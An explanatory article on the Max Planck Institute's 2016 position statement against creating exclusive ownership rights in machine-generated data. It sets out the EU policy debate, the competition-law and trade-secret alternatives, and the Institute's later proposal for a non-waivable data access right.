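# The Max Planck Institute's 2016 Position Statement on Data Ownership and Access to Data

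## The 2016 statement and the question of who owns machine data

The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Position Statement "Data Ownership and Access to Data"* is a short policy paper on whether the European Union should create ownership rights in digital data. The Institute, in Munich, published it on 16 August 2016, while the European Commission was preparing an initiative on the data economy. Its eight authors argued against any new exclusive right in data, meaning a right that its owner can enforce against everyone. They asked lawmakers to look instead at how firms get access to data that other firms hold, but supported regulating access only under certain conditions. The Institute first proposed a specific access right in a second statement, dated 26 April 2017.

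### Publication and authors

The Institute belongs to the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation. By 2016 it had worked on intellectual property and competition law for 50 years, as Hilty, Köklü and Moscon (2016) noted in *Position Statement of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*, their reply to a Commission consultation on publishers and copyright. It regularly sends such opinions to legislators, usually while a proposal is still under consideration.

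Josef Drexl and Reto Hilty, two of the Institute's three directors, are listed first among the 2016 statement's authors. The third director, the economist Dietmar Harhoff, is not an author. The other six authors are Luc Desaunettes, Franziska Greiner, Daria Kim, Heiko Richter and Klaus Wiedemann, all doctoral researchers at the time, and Gintarė Surblytė, a research fellow. Some of them also belonged to a group at the Institute that worked on data regulation more broadly. *Access to data in the data-driven economy* (Richter, Surblytė and Wiedemann, 2016) describes the group's task as finding out whether the data economy needs regulation and how far any regulation should go.

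The text exists in several versions under different titles. The German version, *Ausschließlichkeits- und Zugangsrechte an Daten* ("exclusive rights and access rights in data"), by Drexl, Hilty and colleagues, has 40 numbered paragraphs in six parts and appeared in the journal GRUR International in October 2016 (volume 65, pages 914 to 918). The Institute's catalogue lists the twelve-page English version as Drexl and Hilty (2016), *Position Statement of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*, with a heading that also refers to exclusive rights and access rights. The working paper, No. 16-10 in the Institute's research series, is called "Data Ownership and Access to Data", a title the Institute also used when it announced the statement on its website. "Ownership" was the Commission's word, and the authors preferred the narrower legal term "exclusive rights" in their own heading.

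### Why the question arose

In *Big Data and the Ownership in Data* (2014), the German law professor Thomas Hoeren asked whether the producer, the owner or the driver of a car owns the data in its data recorder. He pointed out that civil law has attached property to tangible goods since Roman times, so property in data seems to contradict its traditional concepts. According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission planned a consultation and an expert group on data ownership and liability, particularly for connected devices.

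Günther Oettinger, the German EU commissioner for the digital economy, then made the question a political one in *Europe's future is digital* (2015), his speech at the Hannover industrial fair on 14 April that year. The economist Wolfgang Kerber later wrote in *Governance of Data* (2016) that Oettinger wanted a virtual and digital law of property that would include data. Out-Law's *Europe needs more 'digital innovation hubs', says commissioner* (2015) quoted him as complaining of "a lack of clarity about who owns these industrial data". He said this uncertainty put industrial know-how at risk and discouraged firms from developing services that analyse data. These two problems may need different remedies, because a firm that wants to analyse data needs access to them, while a manufacturer that fears for its know-how wants to keep others out.

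Three weeks later, on 6 May 2015, the European Commission (2015) published its strategy for a Digital Single Market, a programme for removing barriers to online business between member states. The Commission promised a "free flow of data" initiative for 2016. Much of the initiative concerned national rules that force companies to store data inside one country. But the Commission also undertook to address "the emerging issues of ownership, interoperability, usability and access to data", including for machine-generated data, which sensors, devices or software record without a person composing them. It did not explain what was wrong with the existing law on ownership, or whether ownership and access were one problem or two. The strategy's timetable lists "data ownership" under 2016 but not access. By August 2016 the Commission planned to present the initiative in November, and the Institute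 published its statement in the months before the planned presentation.

According to the Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, the car industry was apparently behind the Commission's interest. His *Data Property* (2017) also identifies a fear that large American companies would take valuable European assets, with Google's self-driving car as the usual example. German industry was divided, however. Hugenholtz records in a note that its main federation, the BDI, did not support a property right in data.

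The sensors in a modern car continuously record traffic, road conditions and engine performance, and developers of self-driving cars can use these records. Oettinger returned to this example in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* on 14 October 2016, two months after the Institute's statement. He called data the "gold of the future" and, in Hugenholtz's summary, named four possible answers to who owns it: the car's manufacturer, the car's owner, the producer of the sensors, or no one. He wanted EU rules to settle the matter, and in January 2017 the Commission put a "data producer's right" up for discussion.

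There is an argument for each answer. The manufacturer designed the system that collects the data. The owner paid for the car, and without someone driving it there would be no data. The sensor producer built the part that measures. In a survey by the ÖAMTC, an Austrian motoring club, three quarters of members said that the data belong to the keeper of the vehicle. *Daten zu verkaufen* (2017), a guest article by Hilty in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, also lists the driver, who need not be the owner, and the makers of software and apps.

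Under the law in force, no one owned machine data, and the dispute was about whether to create a right of ownership. A year after the statement, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition published ten questions and answers for general readers, in which it wrote that no such right existed in the EU, in any of its member states or in any other industrialised country.

### What "owning data" can mean

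Part of the confusion comes from the word "ownership". Kerber explains that people in the technology business use "data ownership" for the position of whoever actually holds the data and can decide on their use and sale. To a lawyer, ownership is a right that only the law can grant. It allows the owner to use, change, destroy and profit from a thing, and it holds against everybody. When a carmaker's engineers call the data "ours", they may therefore be describing control of the data that does not amount to legal ownership.

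The owner of the car does not own the data either, because owning a device does not mean owning what it records. The Institute calls it a common misconception that the user of a mobile phone, or its manufacturer, owns the data the phone records. If someone sells a car, the buyer gets its sensors, but no rule of property law gives the buyer the records that the car has already sent to the manufacturer's server.

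A car's brake sensor readings can illustrate four distinct legal and practical positions. Suppose the car sends the readings to its manufacturer, which encrypts them. The manufacturer has no property right in the readings, but nobody else can access them. Drexl and colleagues call this factual exclusivity, meaning control that comes from holding data and protecting them by technical means. A firm with this control is the data holder.

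The manufacturer can now sell access. It might let an insurance company see the readings on condition that the insurer passes them to no one. The manufacturer's contractual right binds only the insurer. Drexl and colleagues mention that the parties can agree on a penalty for breaking the promise. If the readings end up with a rival carmaker, the manufacturer has no contractual claim against the rival, who never signed the contract. Other rules may help. Kerber notes that tort law protects holders against the destruction of their data and trade secret law against misappropriation, though neither amounts to property.

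An exclusive right would close that gap, because the manufacturer could forbid the rival to use the readings even though the two firms had never dealt with each other. Lawyers say such a right applies *erga omnes*, "towards everyone". Patents and copyright are familiar examples. In this debate, "data ownership" in the legal sense means an exclusive right of this kind.

An access right, by contrast, would allow an independent garage, for example, to demand brake readings from a manufacturer that wants to withhold them. The garage could use the readings for repairs but could not stop anyone else from using them. European law already had one rule of this type in 2016, though only for personal data. Under Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, individuals can obtain data about themselves in a structured format and have one service provider send the data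 directly to another. Drexl and colleagues cite this right to "data portability" as an example of access regulation.

### Personal and non-personal data

Personal data are data that can identify a person in a given context. Data protection law gives people considerable control over them. A company needs consent or another legal basis to process the data, and people can demand to see the data or have them erased. These rights do not amount to ownership, and the Institute considers the slogan "My data belongs to me!" misleading because the law can meet the wish behind it without creating any property.

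Non-personal data are all other data, such as the temperature of a machine tool in a factory. The boundary is hard to draw because methods of identifying people keep improving. For example, a reading from a car's engine may show where a particular person was on a particular evening when it is combined with the time, the place and the vehicle's number. Hugenholtz points out that much of the data from cars relates to a person and so falls under data protection law. An ownership right confined to non-personal data would therefore exclude much of the data from cars, which were its supporters' favourite example.

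The 2016 statement covers both personal and non-personal data but concentrates on non-personal data, where the law left the most open. Kerber sorts data into three groups: data already protected by copyright or a similar right, such as music files; personal data, which have their own legal rules; and a large remainder that has neither. Most sensor data fall into the third group.

### Why data are not like oil

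The Institute rejects the description of data as "the new oil", which politicians and business people often used. Petrol is gone once one driver burns it, but data do not wear out, are easy to copy, and can be used by any number of people at the same time. Economists call such goods non-rival. For example, a city can use a record of potholes to plan repairs while a navigation service uses it to warn customers and a carmaker uses it to tune its suspension.

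Kerber adds that data are excludable because the holder can keep them secret or encrypt them, so others may not be able to use them. This makes data different from a published song or an invention on open sale, which others can copy as soon as it is released.

This control matters less if others can collect the same information themselves. Drexl and colleagues use potholes as their example too, which any firm with vehicles on the road can record, so the information is hardly secret. Information about the inner workings of an engine may be different if the manufacturer's own sensors are the only source. The Institute concedes that information sometimes has a single source, and in those cases the comparison with a scarce good is closest to accurate.

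### The missing definition

Drexl and colleagues complain near the beginning that the Commission was discussing ownership of data without a clear definition of "data". This matters because the word can mean a single sensor reading, a cleaned and sorted collection of readings, or the conclusions an analyst draws from them, and a right in one would have quite different effects from a right in another.

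Herbert Zech, a German law professor, proposed a form that a right for data producers might take. According to Hugenholtz, Zech would define data only by their characters, or bits, regardless of their meaning. Two cars that drive over the same pothole would then produce two separate sets of data, and the owner of one set could not object to the other, although both contain the same information. A right in the information itself would be much broader, because it could prevent the second car's owner from using that car's own measurements.

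The 2016 statement does not offer its own definition of data, and it lists the difficulty of finding one among the practical obstacles to an exclusive right. The Institute came a little closer to a definition in its 2017 questions and answers, where it described the subject of the debate as information in digital form, such as an aircraft's altitude or fuel consumption. It added that the meaning and value of data vary too much with context for any abstract rule to fit all data.

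### The order of the argument

Drexl and colleagues see no need at present for exclusive rights in data. They advise against extending the EU's database right, which protects substantial investment in assembling a database, to individual data, and against special protection for the algorithms that process data. They then consider whether rules against particular kinds of unfair conduct, especially trade secrets law, could achieve what others expected ownership to achieve. The last and longest part of the statement deals with access. They find competition law too narrow and too slow to secure access in most cases, and discuss when special access rules might be justified and how much research is still needed before anyone drafts them.

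## The arguments against an exclusive right in data

The case against ownership takes up paragraphs 4 to 28 of the 2016 statement. Drexl and colleagues start from the position that anyone may use information unless a law forbids it, so anyone who wants an exclusive right must justify it. They find no justification in legal principle, in the need to reward firms for collecting data, or in the needs of trade. They also expect that such a right would do harm and doubt that anyone can define it.

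### Owning the machine

No principle of law requires data to have an owner, and owning a machine does not confer a right in the data it records. But the law often gives a new thing to its maker. In *A legal framework for a data economy* (2016), Zech draws a parallel with section 950 of the German Civil Code, which makes a person who creates a new object from raw material its owner. In a factory, that person is the employer, who bears the economic responsibility, rather than the worker. Zech would likewise give data to whoever is economically responsible for operating the recording device. In *Building a European Data Economy* (2017), Zech adds that an operator who must pay for the harm a machine causes, even without fault, should also benefit from its data.

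These parallels show how a legislature could assign data, but not that it has to. Zech presents the right as a proposal for future law. The comparison with physical objects also has a weakness. According to Kerber (2016), in *A New (Intellectual) Property Right for Non-Personal Data?*, property law gives one owner control over a physical object because one person's use usually interferes with another's, which does not happen with data. Hugenholtz argues that because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the free flow of information, the EU would have to prove that a property right in data is necessary before it could restrict that freedom.

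### Incentives to collect data

Patents and copyright exist mainly because copying is cheap. A company that spends years developing a drug would lose its investment if rivals could immediately sell the same pill, so the law gives the company a temporary monopoly, even though this raises prices. Drexl and colleagues see no comparable problem with data, because firms collect it even without an exclusive right, often as a by-product. For example, a car's brakes need sensors to work properly, whether or not anyone sells the readings.

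Kerber examines this claim with the economic concept of a public good, which many people can use at once and nobody can keep others from using. Private firms supply too little of such goods because they cannot make users pay. Many people can use the same data at once, but data holders can usually exclude others by keeping the data secret. Kerber therefore finds no general shortage of incentives. But he does not treat the rapid growth in data as proof that firms collect the right amount, because the benefits to society may be larger or smaller than the benefits to the firm.

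Even Zech, the best-known supporter of a data right, puts little weight on the need to encourage data production. His 2016 article mentions incentives "to generate and to reveal data", but Kerber reports that Zech rejects the argument about generating data and relies more on the one about revealing it. Manufacturers now build machines whose data outsiders can hardly read, because secrecy is their only protection. Zech argues that a legal right would let them open up their data without losing protection, much as copyright lets programmers set the terms on which they publish open-source software.

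This is plausible for a firm that hides data only because it fears copying. A carmaker that hides repair data to keep independent garages out of the market would have no reason to share them, and an exclusive right would give it a second way to refuse access. Patent law deals with this by making publication a condition of the patent, but Zech's outline of a data right contains no duty to publish.

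The Institute's claim about incentives is weakest for data that are expensive to produce and easy to copy once disclosed. *The economics of ownership, access and trade in digital data* (Duch-Brown, Martens and Mueller-Langer, 2017), a working paper from the Commission's research centre, describes a model of this case by Zhu and colleagues. The model takes into account the cost of creating a database, how far a copier's product replaces the original, and how much income the creator loses as a result.

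Suppose a firm spends €1 million a year measuring the soil in thousands of fields and sells the results for €1.3 million. If a rival copies the results and takes away €200,000 of sales, the firm still makes a profit and keeps measuring. If the rival takes away €400,000, the firm makes a loss and stops, so nobody has the data. Under the model, rivals could copy up to the point where the firm's profit reaches zero. This limit would not apply to data produced as a by-product. The working paper's example is eBay's record of second-hand prices, which eBay would go on producing even if it earned nothing from licences.

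Secrecy does not help the soil firm much, because it sells copies of its data. Kerber accepts that some kinds of data may be expensive and that technology may change the ability to exclude others. If research found a serious problem in a particular sector, he would consider a narrow right for a specific kind of data, though he suggests that a subsidy might work better. The Institute also left this possibility open by writing that it saw no need for an exclusive right "at present". The expense of some data is therefore a reason to study particular sectors, but it does not justify a right in all sensor data across Europe.

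### Trading data without owning them

A second economic argument for property rights is that they make trade easier. Drexl and colleagues reply that data holders can already trade data by controlling access to it in practice and making contracts. They compare data with sports events. In most countries no one has an intellectual property right in a football match, but broadcasters still pay large sums to film one because the organiser controls the stadium and can refuse entry to any camera crew that has not paid.

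The comparison works best for data such as live traffic reports, which lose their value quickly, as recordings of matches do. It works less well for data that stay useful for years. EU law also gives broadcasters an exclusive right in their signal, which they can enforce against pirates with whom they have no contract, but it gives data holders no equivalent right.

Kerber discusses two problems that sellers of information face. The first, described by the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that buyers cannot judge information before they see it and no longer need to pay once they have. With data this is usually manageable, because a seller can describe what a dataset contains without showing the entries. The second, more serious problem is that a buyer can resell the data and undercut the original seller. A contract can forbid resale but does not bind third parties. Sellers can add technical locks,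 or keep the data and sell a service based on them. Google and Facebook, for example, sell targeted advertising without handing their data to advertisers.

The studies of data markets that Kerber cites found obstacles other than a lack of ownership. Many small firms did not see what data could do for them, data formats did not match, and skilled staff were scarce. He warns that there were few such studies. Duch-Brown and colleagues likewise report that firms in complicated data arrangements were fairly satisfied with negotiated contracts.

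Later evidence is less reassuring. Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas, in *Markets for data* (2020), found that firms rarely trade data on a large scale through open marketplaces. Microsoft closed its Azure DataMarket in March 2017 after seven years of poor results, while companies such as Bloomberg sell data through individually negotiated contracts. The three economists conclude that, with the available ways of organising trade, a data market can be large with little control over the data or small with somewhat more control.

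Contracts therefore support trade between partners who know each other, but they have not produced an open market. Ownership is unlikely to produce one either. Once a buyer has reordered numerical data or fed them into an analysis, it may be impossible to tell where they came from, and an owner who cannot recognise the data cannot enforce a right in them. Koutroumpis and colleagues put more hope in reliable records of where data come from and how they were collected.

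### Market power and fair shares

The Institute also expects an exclusive right to strengthen firms that already control large amounts of data and to raise barriers for newcomers. Analysts often combine data from many sources. If each source has an owner, a newcomer needs permission from every owner, and a single refusal can stop the project. Kerber expects that some firms would buy up rights just to demand payment from others, as "patent trolls" do with patents. He adds that constitutions protect property, so a government that made data property might later find it harder to order firms to share them. As he admits, many of these problems can arise from factual control alone, but a right would make them worse.

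This argument assumes that the right goes to the firm that already has the data. Zech's proposal would often give it to someone else, such as the operator of a car, meaning its owner or long-term lessee, whether a consumer or a company. The manufacturer would then have to obtain the data from its customers, who could ask for a lower price or better service in return. For Zech, this fair and efficient division of the benefits is probably the main purpose of the right.

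Kerber replies that a powerful manufacturer would write the transfer of the right into its contract of sale. A customer who wants the car would sign, and the manufacturer would end up with legal title to the data as well as the data itself. Zech sees this danger, and in his 2017 article he writes that the right could be a basis for reviewing such terms for fairness. If the law assigns data to the operator, a clause that takes the data away without compensation departs from the normal rule. He notes that the most hotly debated question was whether courts should also review contracts between companies, and the Commission's answer was yes. Fairness review is a coherent reply to Kerber, but most of the protection then comes from reviewing contracts, which a legislature could introduce without creating a property right.

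Duch-Brown and colleagues use farm machinery to show how hard it is to choose a single owner for data. Manufacturers of tractors and harvesters have claimed exclusive rights in the data from machines that farmers have bought. A farmer might want to show the data to a bank to get cheaper credit. The manufacturer can combine data from thousands of machines and sell them for harvest forecasts. One farm's data add almost nothing to such a forecast, so no farmer will bother to sell them separately. If the manufacturer has exclusive control, the farmer can't use the data to get credit, and if each farmer has exclusive control, the forecast may never be made. Both uses are possible if farmer and manufacturer share the data, but they would still have to negotiate who may pass the data on, and no one can predict from theory alone how well such a deal would work.

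### What the right would cover

Drexl and colleagues also object that nobody can say clearly what the right would protect, who would hold it and how far it would reach. Zech answers that the right would cover the recorded characters but not their meaning, and that it would belong to the operator of the device, last for a short time and forbid only commercial use, including statistical analysis.

Hugenholtz doubts that the distinction between characters and meaning would work in practice. Computers encode content by fixed standards, so whoever copies the file also copies what it expresses. In his example, the director and screenwriter of a film shot with a digital camera have copyright in the film, but the camera is also a machine with a sensor, so its operator could claim a data right in the same file. The new right could also override copyright exceptions, such as those for research, unless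 lawmakers repeated them all.

The objection about research has support from scientists. *Refrain from Creating New IP Rights for Machine-Generated Data*, by ALLEA, the European federation of academies, opposes the right because machines produce much of the data in fields such as astronomy, biology and geology.

It is also unclear where one protected object ends and the next begins. A factory sensor may send readings continuously, and Hugenholtz asks whether the right would attach to the output of an hour, a minute or a second. Zech concedes that ownership is hard to assign when several people's machines work in a network, as automated cars will in traffic, because it is hard to name one responsible operator. He sees no special difficulty where a single machine and operator can be identified.

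Vague boundaries are common in law, and courts often clarify them over time, but they matter more here because an exclusive right binds strangers. Unlike a party to a contract, who can read what it has promised, a stranger would have to work out from the data alone whether someone owns it. By 2017 Zech himself noted that most comments on the proposal were critical.

### The database right

Since 1996 the EU has had one exclusive right that comes close to a right in data, the database right. It protects a maker who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. For 15 years the maker can stop others from taking all or a substantial part of those contents, but individual entries remain free to use.

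The Court of Justice of the EU limited the right in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, one of four judgments of 9 November 2004. The Board organised British racing and kept a database listing the horses in each race. The bookmaker William Hill used some of this information for online betting. The Court held that money spent on finding and collecting existing material counts as investment in a database, but money spent on creating the material does not. The Board had created its race lists by deciding which horses would run. The Court explained that the directive was meant to encourage systems that store and process existing information, not the creation of new information.

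Sensor data are difficult to classify under this distinction between obtaining and creating data. Hugenholtz thinks that a radar or a satellite probably observes facts that already exist, whereas a computer that draws up an airline timetable creates new data. An English court treated the record of a goal in a football match as observed data. Zech criticises the distinction itself because he regards producing data as one way of obtaining them. Hugenholtz also excludes raw data from protection because the law requires a systematic arrangement, while Zech believes that automatic recordings usually meet this requirement. In 2016 it was therefore not fully settled that no one owned machine data. The EU's later Data Act addressed the point for connected products.

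Drexl and colleagues advised against extending the database right to individual data. Experience with the right gives their caution some support. The Commission evaluated it in 2005 and found "no proven impact on the production of databases". American producers had meanwhile increased their output, although the US Supreme Court had ruled in 1991 that effort alone does not earn copyright. The two industries differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law, but it does show that a database industry can grow without such a right. The right nevertheless remains in force, which Hugenholtz takes as a warning that the EU finds it very hard to abolish a right once it exists.

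### Algorithms

The 2016 statement also rejects special protection for the algorithms that find patterns in data. An algorithm is a method for solving a problem step by step, and a program is one way of writing it down. Copyright stops others from copying the program's code but not from using the method, so a competitor may write a different program that sorts pothole readings by the same steps.

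An exclusive right in the method would stop that competitor and might also block people who use the method for quite different purposes, such as finding faults in railway track. Companies can profit from good algorithms in other ways, such as by keeping them secret. Kerber notes that the large technology firms may owe their lead as much to their skill in analysis as to the amount of data they hold.

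### Trade secrets and the pothole

Trade secrets law gives data holders some protection without making them owners. The EU harmonised it in a directive of June 2016, two months before the Institute's statement. Information qualifies if it is not generally known or easily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

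A single pothole reading hardly meets these conditions, but a collection may, because the directive also protects information whose "precise configuration and assembly" is not generally known. If a carmaker combines readings from a whole country into a map of which roads are getting worse, a competitor could not easily reproduce the map, even though it could see any one of the potholes.

Zech reaches a similar result by considering the value of data. The directive's preamble excludes trivial information, but he points out that trivial readings become valuable when someone collects and analyses enough of them. He is more worried about who holds the secret. A factory regards the data from its machine tools as its own business secrets, but the tools' manufacturer may have designed them so that only its engineers can read the data. Trade secrets law tends to favour whoever has control and so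 reinforces the existing distribution of data. This is a fair objection to relying on trade secrets alone, because the Institute itself was concerned about the power of data holders.

### Rules against unfair conduct

If data holders did need more protection, Drexl and colleagues would prefer rules against unfair conduct to a new form of property. Such rules forbid certain ways of obtaining or using data, such as breaking into a server or bribing an employee, without giving anyone an exclusive right to the data. Zech compares trade secrets law with the protection of possession, which lets a person act against a thief without proving ownership.

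Suppose again that a carmaker's encrypted brake readings leak to a rival. Under an exclusive right, the rival would infringe simply by using them. Under the trade secrets directive, the carmaker must show that the readings were secret and that the rival knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained or disclosed them unlawfully. A rival that measures its own brakes acts lawfully. The directive provides much of the protection that contracts lack, though a holder whose data reach an innocent third party is in a weaker position than an owner would be.

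The Institute says that before adopting this alternative, lawmakers should establish that existing law leaves a real gap. Any new rule should also describe the unfair conduct precisely, because a general ban on taking another firm's data would give the holder almost the same power as ownership.

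## Access to data, and why the Institute preferred an access right to ownership

Rules against leaks and theft help firms that already hold data, but not firms that need data they cannot collect. Paragraphs 29 to 40 of the 2016 statement deal with firms in need of data. Suppose a start-up wants to predict when the gearboxes in one make of lorry will fail, but it has no lorries and the manufacturer has all the readings. If the manufacturer also sells maintenance, it has little reason to supply a rival.

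### Competition law as a remedy

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant firms from abusing their position, and refusing to supply can be an abuse. Drexl and colleagues doubt that this rule will give others access to much data.

The start-up would first have to prove that the manufacturer is dominant. Dominance is generally unlikely at a market share below 40%, according to *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), a summary of the Commission's current guidelines by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A manufacturer with 20% of lorry sales would usually not be found dominant. It would have a 100% share if the market were limited to data about its own gearboxes, but the start-up would have to persuade an authority or a court to define the market that narrowly.

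It would then have to show an abuse. The EU courts make firms share protected information only in exceptional circumstances, and the conditions come from three judgments. In *Magill* (1995), television companies in Ireland and Britain refused to let a publisher print their programme listings in a weekly guide to all channels. The Court of Justice found an abuse because the publisher could not get the listings elsewhere and viewers wanted such a guide, which nobody offered.

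*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting sales of medicines. The drug industry relied on the map, and a competitor of the map's owner wanted to use it. The Court held that a refusal to license is abusive if the material is indispensable and the refusal blocks a new product for which there is potential demand, excludes all competition on a secondary market, and has no objective justification. In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's lower court applied these conditions less strictly. Microsoft had withheld information that rivals needed to make their server software work with Windows, and the court accepted that holding back technical development was enough to meet the new-product condition, without proof that the refusal had blocked a specific product.

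All these claimants could name what they wanted, but Drexl and colleagues point out that an analyst searching big data for patterns cannot say beforehand which readings will matter or what product will result. It is therefore hard to show that the data are indispensable. This objection is strong for exploratory research but weaker for an independent garage, which can name the fault codes it needs for a repair.

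Competition cases are also slow, taking 10 to 14 years according to Drexl and colleagues. Sun Microsystems complained about Microsoft in 1998, and the courts were still ruling on the resulting penalty in 2012. In *Data Access and Control in the Era of Connected Devices*, a 2018 study written in a personal capacity for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Drexl adds that only competitors can rely on Article 102 to obtain data. Consumers who cannot get the data from their own devices generally have no claim.

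The law has since moved in favour of claimants. The energy company Enel launched an app in 2018 that helps drivers find charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that such a refusal can be abusive even if the app can survive without the platform. It is enough that the owner developed the platform for outsiders to use and that access would make the app more attractive to consumers.

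The judgment may help firms that want to connect to a data-sharing platform, but a manufacturer that stores readings only for its own use can still invoke the older, stricter condition of indispensability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) deal with "access restrictions" and "refusal to supply" under separate headings. The Android Auto case also supports the complaint about delay, since the Court ruled seven years after Enel launched the app, and the Italian court still had to decide the dispute.

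### Regulation only if problems accumulate

Despite these weaknesses, Drexl and colleagues did not call for access rights in 2016. They wanted more research first, and would regulate access if problems accumulated, perhaps only in particular sectors. The summary of the statement by Drexl and Hilty on the Institute's website likewise recommends principles for special access rules in case such rules are needed.

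This position is compatible with the Institute's view that there is no general market failure in the data economy. Firms can produce enough data and still share too little of it, which may give the state a reason to require sharing. The lorry manufacturer, for example, may record every reading its engineers could want and refuse to give any of them to outsiders. The abundance of sensor data therefore weakens the case for an exclusive right, but it does not show that firms share enough.

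There was also no good evidence in 2016 that data sharing had failed in general, so the Institute was right to keep its conclusion conditional. In *Rights on Data* (2017), an economic analysis of the Commission's later proposals, Kerber still found it unclear whether the data economy had a problem at all, and noted that the United States had no comparable policy debate.

The two kinds of failure are also connected, because a duty to share data could create a shortage that does not exist now. Kerber argues that the incentive to produce data depends partly on keeping others out. The lorry manufacturer would go on fitting sensors, but a firm that sells soil measurements might stop producing them if competitors could demand the results for free. Daria Kim, a co-author of the 2016 statement, later called this conflict an "access-incentives stalemate" and looked to the economics of knowledge and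 innovation for a way to resolve it.

### The Commission's data producer's right

On 10 January 2017 the Commission published the communication *Building a European Data Economy*. The Commission observed that manufacturers sometimes become the de facto "owners" of data from machines they have sold and prevent the user from letting anyone else use the data. It put forward six options for discussion, including guidance on contracts, a duty to give access in return for payment, and the data producer's right.

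A longer staff working document, the European Commission's *free flow of data and emerging issues of the European data economy* (2017), gives the details. The right would cover raw machine-generated data that are non-personal or anonymised. As an exclusive right, it would let its holder license the data and claim damages for unauthorised use.

Like Zech, the Commission's staff wanted to protect only the encoded signs, not their meaning. Drexl replies in his 2018 study that the value of data lies in their meaning, and that an analyst has to use the signs to extract it. If a machine's own sensors are the only source of some information, whoever held a right in the signs would in practice control the information too.

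The two papers differ on who would hold the right. The communication names the owner or long-term user of the device, such as a company that leases a harvester. The staff document considers who invested in creating the data, which could be the manufacturer that developed the machine, the business that paid for it, or both jointly. The parties could agree otherwise by contract. Drexl sees two incompatible purposes, since rewarding investment would favour giving the right to the manufacturer, while freeing users from dependence on the manufacturer would favour giving it to the user.

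Anonymous data make the choice harder still. The manufacturer usually controls the data and would be the one to anonymize them. Drexl finds no explanation of why the car's owner should then acquire a right in the anonymized data.

The staff document lists four possible exceptions:

- Manufacturers could use the data to improve their products and to meet legal duties to monitor them after sale.
- Private firms could obtain certain data in the public interest, such as combined smart-meter readings for balancing the electricity grid.
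- Public bodies could obtain data for purposes such as statistics, town planning and environmental protection.
- Scientists could obtain data for research that is wholly or mainly publicly funded.

The staff also described a weaker variant, a set of purely defensive rights modelled on trade secrets law. The firm that actually holds the data could sue anyone who misappropriated them to claim damages, stop further use and keep products based on the data off the market. Lawmakers could make this protection depend on technical safeguards, and might allow people to pass data on without using them.

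The staff doubted this variant because adopting it on its own would mean assuming that the current distribution of data was fair and efficient, and might entrench manufacturers' existing control. Drexl rejects it more firmly because it would give manufacturers remedies similar to those of intellectual property without requiring them to meet the conditions of trade secrets law. Kerber suggests a milder reading, in which defensive rights would mainly protect holders against destruction of their data, obstruction of access and some kinds of misappropriation.

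### Too little and too much

The Institute replied to the Commission's consultation in its statement of 26 April 2017. Drexl, Hilty and their co-authors object that the data producer's right would do too little for users and create too many obstacles for everyone else.

The right does too little because a strong manufacturer can make users sign it away for free, as Kerber had already warned. The European Commission's staff conceded much of this point. They cited the Coase theorem, which holds that if people can trade a right freely and cheaply, who owns it first has little effect on who ends up using the resource. The staff accepted that users might therefore trade their rights away, depending on their bargaining position, and suggested supplementing the right with bans on unfair terms.

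A user who keeps the right may not benefit either. In his 2018 study, Drexl explains that an exclusive right lets the user forbid the manufacturer to use the data but does not require the manufacturer to provide a copy. The user could threaten a ban to force a deal, but connected machines often rely on the manufacturer to process their data, so a ban could stop the machine from working properly.

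The right is too broad because anyone who needs data from a whole fleet must get permission from every user. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer has sold 10,000 harvesters to 10,000 farms. An engineering firm wants to detect a bearing fault that occurs in one machine in 1,000, so the whole fleet contains about ten examples. The firm already needs a contract with the manufacturer, and the new right would require 10,000 permissions as well. If it costs €50 to find each farm and agree on terms, the firm spends €500,000 before it pays anyone for the data. If only half the farms agree, it gets about five examples of the fault.

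If the manufacturer's standard contract instead transfers every farm's right to the manufacturer, the engineering firm saves the €500,000 because it again needs only one contract. But the farms gain nothing, and the manufacturer can now sue outsiders as well as refuse them access. The two objections therefore describe alternative outcomes, neither of which gives the farms what the Commission wanted for them.

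The exception for manufacturers might not solve the problem, because improving one's own harvesters is different from licensing the fleet's data to another firm. A joint agency could license the data for all the farms, but Drexl rejects mandatory collective management because the agency would have to monitor the lives of practically all citizens to divide the income correctly. This objection is serious for phones and cars but weaker for harvesters, because an agency could count the machines and share the income equally.

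### The farmer and the contractor

The Institute instead proposes a targeted data access right that its holder cannot waive. The 2017 statement illustrates it with a farmer who hires a contractor to work the land with the contractor's own machine. Suppose the machine records the yield and soil moisture for each part of the field and sends the readings to its manufacturer. The farmer wants to plan fertiliser use with the readings, or to give them to a different contractor next year.

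Under the Commission's communication, the contractor would be the data producer because the contractor owns the machine. The farmer would have no right to the readings, although they describe the farmer's own land. Under the Institute's approach, the farmer could demand the readings because the farmer has a legitimate interest in using them. The contractor and the manufacturer could go on using the same readings, since an access right does not exclude other users.

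Because the farmer may have no contract with the manufacturer, Drexl prefers a statutory right to one based on contract law. He would therefore direct the right against whoever actually controls the data, such as the manufacturer or the operator of a data-sharing platform.

A ban on waivers protects the farmer's access to data but not their income. Drexl acknowledges that a manufacturer with a strong bargaining position can raise the price of its machines, so the law cannot easily determine who profits from selling data to others. An access right would therefore not achieve the fair division of benefits that Zech hoped for from ownership, but it would let the farmer change contractors without losing the records of the field.

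Under the more detailed version of the right in Drexl's study, claimants would have to need the data to make a device work properly or to receive a service based on them. Nobody could transfer the right, so a data broker could not collect claims from thousands of farmers and use the data for other purposes. Courts could presume that the owner or long-term user of a device has a legitimate interest, but the data holder could rebut this. The right would also apply to trade secrets, though the holder could demand confidentiality. If the readings reveal how the contractor runs the business, confidentiality would matter as much to the contractor as to the manufacturer.

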